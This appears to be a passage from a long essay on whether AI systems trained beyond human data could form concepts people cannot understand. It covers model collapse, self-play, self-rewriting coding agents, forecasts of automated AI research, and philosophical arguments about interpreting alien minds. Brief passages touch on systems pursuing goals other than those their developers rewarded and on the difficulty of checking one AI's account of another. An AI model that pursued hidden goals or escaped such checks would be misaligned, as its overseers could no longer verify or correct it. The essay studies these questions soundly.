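A commenter offered a harder case, in which people with the same kind of brain sailed the same sea. Traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a third island away from their route and track its position against the stars as they travel. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators found it very hard to understand maps drawn from above. Different tools and tasks had given each group concepts that baffled the other. But scholars eventually worked out the navigators' method well enough to describe it, so outsiders could learn these concepts.

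Moral concepts may be less widely shared than physical ones. Another commenter expected an AI to find the concept of a tree more readily than the concept of justice, because human ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Learning what people consider just helps a system that has to predict what courts and governments will do, but not one that only plays chess or proves theorems.

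The philosopher Nicholas Rescher goes further in *Extraterrestrial Science*. He argues that science depends on the physical, biological and social make-up of the inquirers, so people should presume that the science of remote aliens is beyond them. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, he doubts that Alice and Bob would observe the same things. Different senses alone are a weak barrier, however. People can't sense radio waves or X-rays, but they have learned a great deal from instruments that turn them into pictures. Different interests may be a stronger barrier, because no instrument can give people a reason to care about what it detects.

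Some subjects may also lack short summaries. Engineers design a good cipher so that nobody without the key can predict its output from any simple feature of the message. Where a summary exists, it may be too long for a person to hold in mind. Wentworth's example is the DNA that trees of one species share, which can count as natural because it predicts facts about a vast number of trees. People can still refer to the sequence, estimate it and study its properties. An AI with a larger memory could reason with all of it, and people might then know exactly what the AI was thinking about but be unable to follow its reasoning.

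Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that convergence is already normal, including measurements suggesting that different neural networks form similar internal representations. Most of those networks learned from human text and photographs, so they are a poor test of what a system trained without such data would do.

### People as universal explainers

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can think anything that a thinking machine can. He starts from the claim that all thinking is computation. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and human brains are universal in this sense. Deutsch concludes that people are limited only by speed and memory, and he expects technology to equalise both. His argument would apply even if machines developed concepts very unlike human ones.

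*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help people past it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no aid could help, part of the world would be inexplicable, and he considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural.

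The comparison with the supernatural is unfair to Rees, because quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees for reasons that aren't supernatural. Deutsch needs a reason to think that people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and his 2019 essay suggests one. Early humans copied complicated new behaviour, such as making fire, by guessing what each action was for, and no other living ape can do this. That is evidence of an important difference between people and other apes, but it doesn't show that people can understand everything. Evidence either way would be hard to find, because nobody can give an example of an idea that no person could have. Conitzer doubts that human intelligence is universal, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel has argued that there are facts beyond any human concepts.

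It is also doubtful that being able to carry out a computation means being able to understand it. A small child can learn every operation in a calculation about semiconductors and still have no idea what it is for. A network with a billion weights does roughly two billion multiplications and additions to produce each word. A person doing one a second, nonstop, would need about 63 years per word and would still understand little about why the network had produced it. A faster calculator would shorten the work without adding any understanding. A commenter on Deutsch's argument compared this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following a rule book. The commenter added that extra memory built seamlessly into a person's brain might bring real understanding, but that the person might then be unable to explain the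 idea to anyone else.

Deutsch can answer that understanding doesn't require anyone to repeat the whole calculation. An astronomer can explain an eclipse without tracking every atom in the Moon. People need an explanation, and he claims they can grasp any explanation that exists. Even if he is right, finding the one that makes a particular system less opaque could take a very long time.

Many capable systems may not contain explanations. Deutsch himself denies that chess programs think. He says they improved because their designers confined them ever more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal, whereas a thinking machine could decide to lose or invent a new game. He expects that anyone who wants to build such a machine will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective. Yet this kind of training has since taken AI from board games to olympiad mathematics, so a system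 can become very capable without thinking in his sense.

The endgame tablebase may be an extreme case. If some of its wins have no pattern, they have no explanation for a person or a machine to grasp, so chess players could not learn them even if Deutsch is right that people can understand every explanation.

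## The view that a system cut off from people stops improving

People who predict alien minds and people who predict shared concepts both assume that a system can keep improving without human guidance. Some researchers doubt this. They expect a system that learns only from itself to get worse, or at best stop improving, in which case it would never have superhuman ideas that people might struggle to understand. Their evidence comes from models trained on their own output, and their main argument comes from information theory.

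### Copies of copies

Wong's article warned of model collapse in February 2024. That July, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described it in detail. Each generation of a model trains on the output of the generation before, and errors build up. In early collapse the model loses rare cases, and in late collapse its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that a finite sample usually misses some rare events, so the next model can't learn about them.

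A bell curve is enough to produce the effect. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them, throws the measurements away, draws 100 new heights from the curve and fits another. The curve has a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A maximum-likelihood fit chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable, and this means using the sample's own mean and variance. But a sample's mean lies in the middle of that particular sample, so the points are on average slightly closer to it than to the true mean. The expected variance after one fit is therefore only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026) recall in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. With 100 samples it shrinks by 1 per cent a round, so after *t* rounds

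E[σ²ₜ] = 0.99ᵗ × σ²₀.

After 100 rounds the expected variance is about 37 per cent of the original, and after 500 rounds it is about 0.7 per cent.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, and the expected variance then stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in individual runs still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves only three-quarters of the starting value. The variance shrinks in most runs, and a few runs in which it grows very large keep the average up.

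Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model with 125 million weights. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely possible next words, so lower is better. Training on real Wikipedia text cut this from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on text from their predecessors, scored 20 to 28 points worse. In one example, a ninth-generation model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. This output was unintelligible, but it contained no hidden idea. The experiment probably exaggerated the loss of variety, because the researchers generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations.

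Collapse can also be slow. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) modelled a text as word frequencies and proved that a word with λ appearances in the original text survives *k* rounds of recursive training with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). A word that appeared 1,000 times is more than 99.9 per cent likely to survive 100 rounds, while a word that appeared once will almost certainly have disappeared. For data that follow a bell curve, the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, and real training sets are very large.

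### Keeping the original data

These experiments discarded the old data in every round, which AI companies have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Later models made worse predictions when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but did as well as the first model or better when the new stories were added to the originals. The larger amount of data did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely generated stories still got worse. With image models, however, error rose slowly even when the original photographs were kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

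In the bell-curve example, a bound that Turgeman and Tirer proved implies that the expected variance never falls below 98 per cent of its true value if someone keeps the 100 real heights and every later batch, even if all the later batches are artificial. They also showed that if each batch contains a fixed share of fresh real data, however small, the fitted curve eventually converges on the true one. Nobody has to label which data is real, although convergence is very slow when most of the data is artificial.

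Without fresh data, however, the curve never converges on the truth. The original measurements keep it from drifting far, but generating more heights from it adds no information about real people. Decay is therefore avoidable, and the more serious prediction is that a closed system would level off.

### The data-processing inequality

The general argument for a plateau uses a theorem about mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to self-training. Let *X* be whatever the model should learn about, *D* the data and *Z* the trained model. If the model learns about *X* only through the data, then

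*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*).

This is the data-processing inequality. Suppose a photograph of a car is so blurred that the last digit on its number plate could equally be a 3 or an 8. Software can sharpen the picture, but no processing of it can determine which digit was on the plate.

The proof counts the information that *D* and *Z* together give about *X* in two ways:

*I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *D* | *Z*).

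The second term on the left is the information about *X* that the model adds for someone who already has the data. It is zero because the model has no other source. The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) can't exceed *I*(*X*; *D*).

In self-training, each model learns only from the output of the model before it, so information about *X* can only stay the same or fall from one model to the next. The popular version of this argument is that models can't create information beyond their training data.

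Li and colleagues saw this kind of decline in a model that judged other models' answers. They asked it to work out for itself what each user wanted, then trained it repeatedly on its own past judgements. It judged the same answers in each round, but accepted fewer each time and ended up rejecting almost all of them. Each criticism looked reasonable on its own, so the drift would have been hard to notice from inside the loop.

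### Go and chess without human games

By then, game programs had improved enormously without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without data from human games and went on to beat earlier versions that had defeated the best human players, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts. It began with random weights and learned through the loop of search and self-play that AlphaZero later used, simulating 1,600 continuations for each move. DeepMind reported in Nature that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

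DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate moves from games between strong human players. This network played better at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within a day. The imitating network remained better at predicting what human professionals would play.

That comparison is between imitation and self-play, so it can't show whether human games are a useful starting point for self-play. A second match came closer to testing this. AlphaGo Master had learned from human games before improving through self-play, and it also used features of the board that people had designed. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games, beat it 89 games to 11. The systems differed in other ways too, but human examples were clearly unnecessary for reaching a level far above any person's.

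AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish, reported in Science in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. In Go, it trained on 140 million of its own games and won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Of the four kinds of human grounding, only the choice of task remained in both programs.

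### Where the new knowledge comes from

The inequality applies only if nothing outside the loop affects the training. A verifier is outside the loop. If *S* is the signal it provides, Li and colleagues show that the limit for each round becomes

*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₜ).

The added term is the information in the signal that the model did not already contain. In the number-plate example, it would be a second photograph from a different angle. Random guessing adds no information of its own, but it produces varied answers for the verifier to select from, and training then makes the successful ones more likely.

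A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. If a model passes a test one time in four, each verdict carries about 0.81 bits on average. If it always passes or always fails, the verdict carries none, because the result is predictable. A self-taught player of noughts and crosses has nothing more to learn from the results once it plays perfectly, and a beginner at chess learns little from losing every game to a champion. Self-play avoids the beginner's problem because the opponent is always equally strong.

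The signal must also stay independent of the model. It loses that independence if the judge changes along with the model, as happened with the judge that rejected almost everything. For qualities such as tone, which no program can check, Li and colleagues recommend fixed criteria or a fixed judge. People usually write those criteria, or the text from which the judge learned, so it is hard to remove human grounding in these subjects without losing the only stable signal.

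The rules of chess fit on a few pages and already determine the best move in every position. A mind with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from them, so by the standard measure of information it would learn nothing from the result of a game. Yet AlphaZero's network contains megabytes of knowledge about chess. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the standard measure is the wrong one here because it ignores how much computation is needed. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them may take longer than anyone can wait. For an observer with limited computing power, being told the primes is therefore new information in practice.

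Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for such observers. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit, they find the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions of the data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which is the structure that this observer can learn. The second term is whatever still looks random to it.

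Researchers tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned everything about rule 15, which only produces a repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, because its results look random to any observer that can't carry out the full calculation. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power. The three rules are tiny, almost identical programs, but only rule 54 produced a large amount of learnable structure.

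The popular version of the inequality is true of facts that could have been otherwise. For example, AlphaZero could not learn from self-play who won the 1972 world chess championship. But the popular version is misleading about the consequences of rules, which a system can discover by computing them. A system with no human data and no measurements could therefore improve a great deal at games, mathematics and parts of programming. In medicine or history it would need outside evidence, though that evidence could come from instruments instead of people. Even where a system can compute the consequences of rules, there may not be anything to learn from them, as Rule 30 shows.

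### A model that sets its own problems

A fixed set of problems stops being useful once a model can solve all of them. In *Absolute Zero*, the model sets itself new ones. It writes a short program with an input, and a computer runs the program to check that it works and to find the correct output. The model then makes several attempts at the resulting problem, and its success rate *r* determines the reward for having set it:

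- If *r* is 0 or 1, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise, the reward is 1 − *r*.

The model gets a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for setting a problem that it solves one time in four. It gets only 0.1 for a problem that it solves nine times in ten, and nothing for one that it never solves. The best strategy is therefore to set problems that are very hard but still solvable. As the model improves, the reward for old problems falls, so it has to find harder ones. For solving a problem, the model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the computer's. It loses points for wrong answers, and more for answers in the wrong format.

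One version, which had 7 billion weights and had already been trained on code, gained an average of 15.2 points in mathematics after training on problems it had set itself, none of which came from the mathematics tests. Other coding models, trained by reinforcement learning on expert-selected problems, gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Across mathematics and coding together, the best self-taught version scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

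The title refers only to data added during this stage of training. The scoring depended on running the code and no longer had any human grounding, but the model's earlier training, its language and, in part, the choice of task still did. The inherited knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal. Among the versions with a background in code, the overall gain rose with size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. A sceptic could reasonably say that self-play was drawing out abilities the model had already learned from human writing.

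Cowsik and colleagues' network is a better answer to that objection, because it improved at predicting real text without training on any. Its abilities were far more modest than a language model's, so no system has yet reached that level of general reasoning without first learning from people.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A system might also improve the way it works. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb for solving problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help, but such proofs are almost never possible in practice.

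Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system began with one coding agent, a language model with software that let it run commands and edit files. Each round had four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
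3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a coding test, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on problems in real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to review their own work. They improved less when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that better agents were better at making improvements. They also improved less when the system kept only the latest agent, because some changes that looked unpromising led to good ones later.

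All four kinds of human grounding remained. The language model had learned from human writing, and its weights never changed. The agents worked from English instructions, and people had written the tests and chosen coding as the task. Zhang and colleagues had also fixed the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive. A 2026 successor called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this has brought gains in several fields.

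### How far self-improvement had gone by 2026

Yang's Stanford thesis includes two further results from 2026. In the first, a language model with a fixed stock of human text wrote extra training material for itself and became more capable, without help from a stronger model. This is consistent with the inequality because the extra material can make explicit what was only implicit in the original text. In the second, AI searched through more possible designs for learning algorithms than human researchers could have tried by hand. People still supplied the text in the first case and the research goals in both, and the models worked in human language.

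In Martin Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026), Yang cautioned that people still decided which part of an AI system's code the AI should improve, and that AI was not good enough at judging its own results. He called verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems". Without it, the process could stop after its first round. Schlak reported in July that Anthropic's developers were using AI to write more than 80 per cent of their code but had to check it line by line.

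Others are more optimistic. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as writing that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", but it describes current AI systems as assistants that human programmers direct. Jeff Clune, who helped design the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Schlak that there was about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five.

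Sceptics now mostly argue about the speed and range of improvement. Transformer also quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who says that AI research involves skills nobody has written down, such as knowing which experiment is worth running. Recording experts at work and learning how to use the recordings could take years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments where AI models learn by trial and error, says a shortage of human experts limits how fast it can build them. Self-driving cars needed decades of development, partly because a car can't crash millions of times to learn.

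Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to get round this by finding a more efficient way to learn. He argues that such a method must exist because a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. But teenagers have years of experience of the physical world before their first lesson, so the comparison is less favourable to a system trained only on a computer. If Reed and McIntyre are right, self-taught systems will move furthest beyond people in subjects where a computer can easily check the answers, and will depend on people for longer where the only check is human judgement.

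## The view that an intelligence nobody could interpret could not be recognised

Most predictions that machines will become incomprehensible assume that people would still recognise them as intelligent. Some philosophers doubt this. If nobody could make sense of anything a system did, it is unclear on what grounds anyone could call it intelligent rather than random or broken.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, people could not understand it. He thought that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, and lions share few of those activities. Just before this, he described travellers who have mastered a foreign language but still can't understand the people who speak it. But if nobody can understand the lion, it is unclear how anyone could tell that it was talking and not just roaring.

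### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) argued against the idea that different peoples or periods may think in systems of concepts so different that nothing in one has a counterpart in another. He noticed that the usual examples undermine themselves. For instance, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contains a picture of the world too alien to match up with English, but he described that picture in English.

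Davidson assumes that two speakers share a system of concepts if someone could translate each one's language into the other's. On this assumption, people could not translate any significant part of a completely alien mind's language. A quick argument against the possibility of such a mind is that any evidence that nobody can interpret an activity is equally good evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson agrees with the conclusion, but he admits that simply asserting it would amount to defining language as whatever people can translate, so he gives further reasons.

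One argument for this view is that speech and belief depend on each other. Someone who asserts that hard work brings success must intentionally present themselves as believing it. It is hard to see how an observer could credit a speaker with such specific beliefs and intentions without translating the speaker's words. An observer who can't translate any of the words therefore has little basis for thinking they express beliefs.

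Another reason is that other tests for a language fail. One proposed test is whether noises organise the speaker's world, which they might do even if nobody could translate them. Davidson replies that a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it, just as people can organise a closet only by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. An observer who can tell which things a language sorts has already begun to translate it.

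The noises might instead count as a language because they fit the speaker's experience. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so on this test a completely alien mind would be one whose beliefs were mostly true but impossible to translate.

The last step in Davidson's argument is that people do not understand truth independently of translation. He relies on a test devised by the logician Alfred Tarski. An adequate account of truth for German, written in English, must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence, so nobody could write the statement without a translation.

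This is the weakest step, because Tarski's test requires a translation into the language of whoever is giving the account, who need not be human. Speakers of an alien language could write the same kind of statement about their own sentences. People would be unable to write it in English, but that would be a fact about English speakers and wouldn't show that the alien sentences weren't true.

Davidson also considers whether an intermediary could show that a language is beyond human reach. Suppose that people can translate Saturnian, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian, which is too different from English for people to translate. Davidson argues that people would still have to know that the Saturnians were really translating, and might begin to doubt their own translation of what the Saturnians told them. Developers would face the same difficulty if they relied on one AI model to explain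 what a more advanced one was thinking. They would need another check, such as whether the explanations correctly predicted what the advanced model did next.

### Assuming that speakers are mostly right

Partial failures of translation are easier to understand. Suppose a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, goes past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use the word "yawl" for both kinds of boat. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. Listeners often reinterpret a speaker's words in this way so that the speaker's beliefs make sense.

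Someone interpreting an unknown language starts out knowing neither what the speaker believes nor what the sentences mean, and needs each to work out the other. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is right about most things. If the speaker accepts a sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, the interpreter provisionally translates the sentence as "It is raining". As more translations fit together, the interpreter can start to identify the speaker's mistakes.

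Davidson thinks interpreters have no alternative to the principle of charity, because people can identify a disagreement only against a background of agreement. He concludes that no interpreter could have good grounds for thinking that another speaker's ideas differed fundamentally from the interpreter's own.

This allows errors that an interpreter might never notice. In the boat example, charity led the listener to a less obvious meaning because the listener could see the mast. A system that had learned from measurements no person could follow might use a familiar word for an unfamiliar idea, and people who assumed agreement would take the word in its usual sense. Davidson quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine on a similar point, that translators are bound to fit alien patterns of thought to their own. Davidson adds that when others think differently, no evidence can settle whether the difference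 lies in their beliefs or in their concepts.

### Patterns in a grid of dots

Davidson's argument is about speakers, but a system could be very capable without using a language. In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) defends an account of belief that applies to anything whose behaviour people can predict. He starts from the idea that data contain a pattern if there is a shorter way to describe them than listing every item.

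His example is a grid of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, with blocks of ten black dots alternating with blocks of ten white ones. Listing the colour of each dot takes 900 bits, but the rule fits in a sentence. If each dot has a one in four chance of changing colour, the most efficient code gives the rule and then the exceptions. This takes about 730 bits on average, so the pattern is still there. If the chance is one in two, the rule saves no bits and the pattern has gone.

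Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a two-dimensional relative of the cellular automata that Finzi and colleagues used. Each cell of a grid is on or off, and has eight neighbours. At each step:

- A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is.
- A cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next step.
- Every other cell is off at the next step.

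Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that, after four steps, has the same shape one cell further along a diagonal. Predicting where it will be after 400 steps by updating every cell of a 200-by-200 grid takes 16 million applications of the rule. Someone who recognises the glider can divide 400 by four and say that it will have moved 100 cells diagonally. This shortcut fails if the glider hits something on the way, but it is usually worth the risk. Strictly speaking, nothing in the grid moves, since cells only turn on and off, but Dennett's view is that the pattern is real.

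Someone could in principle build a computer inside the Game of Life from gliders and other parts, and have it play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see the whole pattern would see only a hazy glow. Someone who guessed that the glow was a chess player could predict much of what came next by working out a good move, rather than by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

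Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by assuming that it acts sensibly on its beliefs and goals. People do this with one another all the time. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes towards them, which nobody could do by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals through the nerves. For Dennett, beliefs are real because attributing them to people lets us predict so much with so little effort.

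Dennett's account supports only part of the view that people could not recognise an uninterpretable intelligence. A viewer who never thought of chess would see nothing intelligent in the hazy glow. But Dennett says a pattern exists if an efficient description of it exists, whether or not anyone can come up with one. He thinks creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that people miss. His account therefore allows for an intelligence that no human could recognise, as long as some other observer could in principle find the pattern in its behaviour.

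Dennett also thinks two interpretations can be equally good and still disagree. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each use their own account of a woman called Ella to predict what she will do. Both are usually right, but they are wrong on different occasions, and each dismisses the failures as noise. They may disagree even about her most important decisions, and there may be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs. If that can happen with a person, two research teams could produce equally successful but conflicting accounts of what an AI system wants.

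### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more extreme result. They were studying how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics also applies to people watching a machine. They describe an agent by two things:

- A reward function *R*, which gives the value to the agent of each action in each situation.
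- A planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes.

The agent's behaviour is then *p*(*R*). An observer who sees only the behaviour has to work out both parts from their combined effect.

Suppose a machine can either open a valve or leave it shut, and always opens it. At least three explanations fit:

| What the machine values | Value of opening | Value of leaving shut | How it chooses | Result |
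|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the valve | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Opens |
| Not opening the valve | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Opens |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Always opens, whatever the values | Opens |

A machine that perfectly maximises a reward and one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward would do the same thing in every situation, so more observation will not help anyone tell them apart. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner, which chooses the machine's actions, might ignore the rewards completely.

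When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Adding two minus signs, one to the rewards and one to the way of choosing, turns a program for the maximiser into a program for the minimiser, and the same change turns it back. The two programs therefore have almost the same length, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

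Simplicity even favours some explanations that seem obviously wrong. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The third explanation in the table contains little else, so it is always close to the shortest. A realistic account of a person needs much more detail. In experiments, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human goals and biases would have to specify the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes the realistic account more complicated than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it, partly because nobody has precisely defined a realistic account.

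The result can be avoided in principle, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, take little code.

Davidson might reply that the first two explanations are the same one in different words. Dennett quotes him comparing rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Engineers similarly switch between maximising a reward and minimising a loss without changing what a program does.

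But the difference matters to anyone who wants to help. If a person keeps buying cigarettes, a friend needs to know whether they want to smoke or want to stop and can't. A person's feelings might settle the question, but it is less clear what would settle it for a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that guessing wrong can have serious consequences. If observers know nothing about the planner, then whatever they do to serve the agent's goals, the result will be at least half as bad as possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

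People avoid this problem with one another by assuming that others' choices mostly serve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a belief a normative assumption, and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally. Davidson's principle of charity has a similar role, but he thinks it cannot lead interpreters badly wrong, because without it there would be nothing to be wrong about. On Armstrong and Mindermann's account, behaviour can't confirm a normative assumption, so relying on one may lead interpreters to serve the opposite of what an agent wants.

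Developers who study an AI system have other evidence, because they know which reward they used in training and can examine the network. This evidence makes some explanations much more plausible than others, although a system may come to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded.

### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel thinks that arguments like Davidson's make reality depend too much on human minds. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he argues against the idea that whatever exists must be something people could conceive of. He compares the human race to people whose mental age never passes nine. These people could never understand some truths that others can. There might be beings whose abilities exceed ours by as much as ours exceed theirs, and who understand truths that we never will.

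Nagel's comparison is a good reason to think that some truths may be beyond people. It is a weaker reply to the claim that people could not recognise a mind completely unlike their own. Someone with a mental age of nine can talk to other adults, shares most of their everyday beliefs, and can often tell that those adults know more. Likewise, Nagel's superior beings would be only partly unintelligible to us.

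Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, argues that Nagel also misjudges Davidson. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in facts beyond human concepts, but doesn't answer Davidson's argument about truth and translation. Edward adds that Davidson could accept that some truths are beyond human understanding, as long as a human language can express them. In Edward's chess example, a child who knows the rules watches a player resign. The players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler cases.

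The child knows what a king, a move and checkmate are, so the explanation contains no unfamiliar concept, but the child still can't understand it. In the same way, a superior being's ideas might translate into familiar English that no person could follow, which would make them unlearnable. This weakens the reassurance that AI developers can take from Davidson, because people may not understand a translation of what a machine thinks, even if one is always possible.

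### Minds that are closed to some ideas

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn calls the kind of limit that Nagel had in mind "cognitive closure". A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons exist anyway. McGinn sees no reason to expect the human mind, also a product of evolution, to be open to everything. He argues that people are closed to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness.

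A mind that can't form the idea that explains something may still notice that an explanation is missing. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, because it can't perceive them. But it could see water freeze or wood burn, wonder why, and remain puzzled forever. People could be in a similar position with a machine. They might see that it reliably solved a problem, and know that something explained its success, without being able to form an idea of what that was.

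Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory of something with being unable to grasp that theory intuitively. McGinn's evidence is that explanations of consciousness leave people baffled, but people might have the right theory and still find it baffling. Conitzer, for example, describes physicists who can predict quantum experiments without an intuition for quantum theory. The distinction matters for AI because a theory that nobody finds intuitive can still make predictions that engineers can use and test.

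McGinn later moved some way towards Davidson, arguing in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme* that people cannot even form the idea of a completely alien system of concepts. To know that someone has the concept of red, an observer must have it too. If the observer shares the other mind's concepts, that mind isn't completely alien. Otherwise, the observer can point at the alien and talk about "its concepts", but has no idea what the phrase refers to. McGinn still allows that such systems may exist, whereas Davidson thinks the suggestion makes no sense.

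But besides pointing, people can describe an unfamiliar concept by its effects, for example as whatever lets a machine predict earthquakes a week ahead. A person blind from birth can learn in this way that red is the colour of stop signs and ripe tomatoes. Such knowledge leaves out a great deal, but it is enough to tell that someone else has a useful concept.

Nicholas Rescher doubts that people could understand alien science. He accepts that aliens would live in the same world as people, but thinks they might ask different questions about it and sort it into different categories. The astronomer Carl Sagan was more optimistic, arguing that aliens and people would share mathematics and the laws of physics and could use them to start a conversation. Rescher replies that aliens living under the same laws might still describe them in different terms.

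Whiteson (2026) suggests in *Do aliens do physics?* that aliens might understand even time and causation differently from people, and might develop technology without the theories that people would use to explain it. If so, people might recognise a spacecraft as an impressive achievement but find its makers' science incomprehensible, or find that its makers had no science.

### Testing the argument on a chess engine

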